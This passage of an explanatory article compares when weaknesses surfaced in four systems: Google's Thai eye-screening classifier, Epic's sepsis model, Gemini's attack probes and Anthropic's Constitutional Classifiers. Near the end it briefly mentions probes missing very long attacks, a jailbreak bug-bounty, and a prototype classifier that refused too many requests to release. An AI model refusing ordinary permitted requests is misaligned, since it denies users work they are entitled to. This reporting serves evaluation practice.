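The classifier is equally accurate on the photographs it grades in all three rows, so measuring that accuracy can't reveal the differences in outcome. Sending every rejected patient to a specialist multiplies unnecessary referrals by six. If those patients don't make the journey, the programme finds 77 of the 100 cases, close to the human graders' 74%.

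Google's team kept the system but changed the study rules so that a specialist reviewed rejected photographs together with the patient's records before deciding whether to make a referral. They also worked with nurses to design later studies.

A later study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022), covered 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The classifier detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked its work. The false-positive rates were almost equal, at 4.6% for the classifier and 4.5% for the specialists.

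These results suggest that the main problems were the photographs and the rule for handling rejected ones, rather than the classifier. Retraining the classifier to grade clear photographs more accurately would have solved neither. In the study, 31.5% of patients were still referred, some because of ungradable photographs or poor eyesight, so a clinic would need enough specialists to see them.

### Epic's sepsis model

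Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic's model gives hospital patients a risk score that it updates throughout their stay, and hospitals can have it alert staff when the score passes a threshold.

Epic's favourable evidence came from internal validation. The company measured how well the model ranked patients in data from the health systems that had supplied its development data, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Nobody had run an invariance test, which would have altered the inputs to see whether the predictions held steady, so the case can't show that a robustness check misled anyone. It belongs here because hospitals faced the same decision about a model that did well in the developer's evaluation but poorly on realistic data.

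*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, its sepsis model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. The low base rate partly explains the 12% figure, but it doesn't explain the missed cases.

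Wong and colleagues also compared the model with the existing method, doctors' own judgement. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified 183 (7%) to whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. It flagged 6,971 hospital stays altogether, or about 38 for each of those 183 patients. Doctors were already treating many of the other sepsis cases it caught, so its detection rate of 33% overstates how much it could have added.

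Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations found AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. The highest matches the top of Epic's own range. Epic's figures may well have been right for some hospitals, but no hospital could have known from the figures whether they applied to it. Some of the variation arises because researchers differ in how they define sepsis and in whether they score each patient or each prediction.

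#### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the Michigan study, arguing that the researchers had not done the analysis and tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. A better threshold could have changed the balance between misses and false alarms, but not the AUC of 0.63.

In November 2022, Epic released a second version of the model. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the original was a regression model with the same fixed coefficients at every hospital. The new version combines many decision trees, and each hospital trains it on its own data to address differences between hospitals. It also predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, which makes it clearer what the model is supposed to detect.

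The second version ranks patients better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays at four large US health systems, where the model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92. The patients and definitions differ from those in Michigan, so the gain over 0.63 is not an exact measure of the improvement.

The same evaluation found that performance still varied considerably between institutions and that staff received a great many alerts, few of them correct. A model can have a high AUC and still produce mostly false alarms when a condition is rare, as in the clinic with a 2% base rate. Even when the model has been trained on local data, the study recommends that each hospital validate it locally, plan how staff will handle false alarms and find ways to silence some alerts.

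### When the realistic test took place

The four systems differ most in how far each had got before anyone measured its weakness.

| System | Stage at which the weakness appeared | Who found it | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini probes | Research before deployment | The developer | New designs, or training at 22 times the cost |
| Constitutional Classifiers | After human testing of a prototype, before release | The developer | A rebuilt system that needed new human testing |
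| Thai eye screening | A study with patients in working clinics | The developer's own research team | Extra journeys for patients and extra work for nurses |
| Epic's sepsis model | After wide adoption by hospitals | Outside researchers | Missed cases and false alarms wherever hospitals relied on a version that performed badly |

Google found the gap in its probes early, when fixing it still required only researchers and computers. The team found it by looking for kinds of input that Gemini accepts but the probes' training data lacked, and building a test for them. Very long attacks would have been hard to find by sampling live traffic, since attacks are rare and most prompts are short.

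Anthropic could have saved some money by reversing the order of its tests. Its bug-bounty programme paid $95,000, mostly for attacks on a prototype that refused too many requests to be released. Running the prototype silently on a few thousand conversations would have revealed the refusal rate within days. The order made sense for research, because Sharma and colleagues first wanted to know whether any classifier could withstand such attacks. A company preparing a product would usually do better to run the cheaper test first.

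In Thailand, the team could have had some warning of part of the problem by counting the ungradable photographs left out of the 2019 test, although the share might have been different in the clinics' lighting. The queues, slow connections and burden of extra journeys were much harder to foresee from stored photographs. These problems appeared in a study at 11 clinics, so the team could change the rules before more patients were affected.

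Of the four systems, Epic's probably did the most harm, although nobody can say how much. Wong and colleagues measured how many cases the model missed, not how many deaths a better model would have prevented, and doctors treated many of the patients it missed. Hospitals that ignored the alerts lost mainly staff time, but the harm could have been greater at hospitals that took the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient was well.

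The late discovery was also the most avoidable of the four. The Michigan researchers needed stored records, the model's scores and a definition of sepsis, which a large hospital could have assembled before turning on any alerts. Epic had an incentive to sell the model and each hospital could assume that others had checked it, so for years nobody was specifically responsible for testing it.
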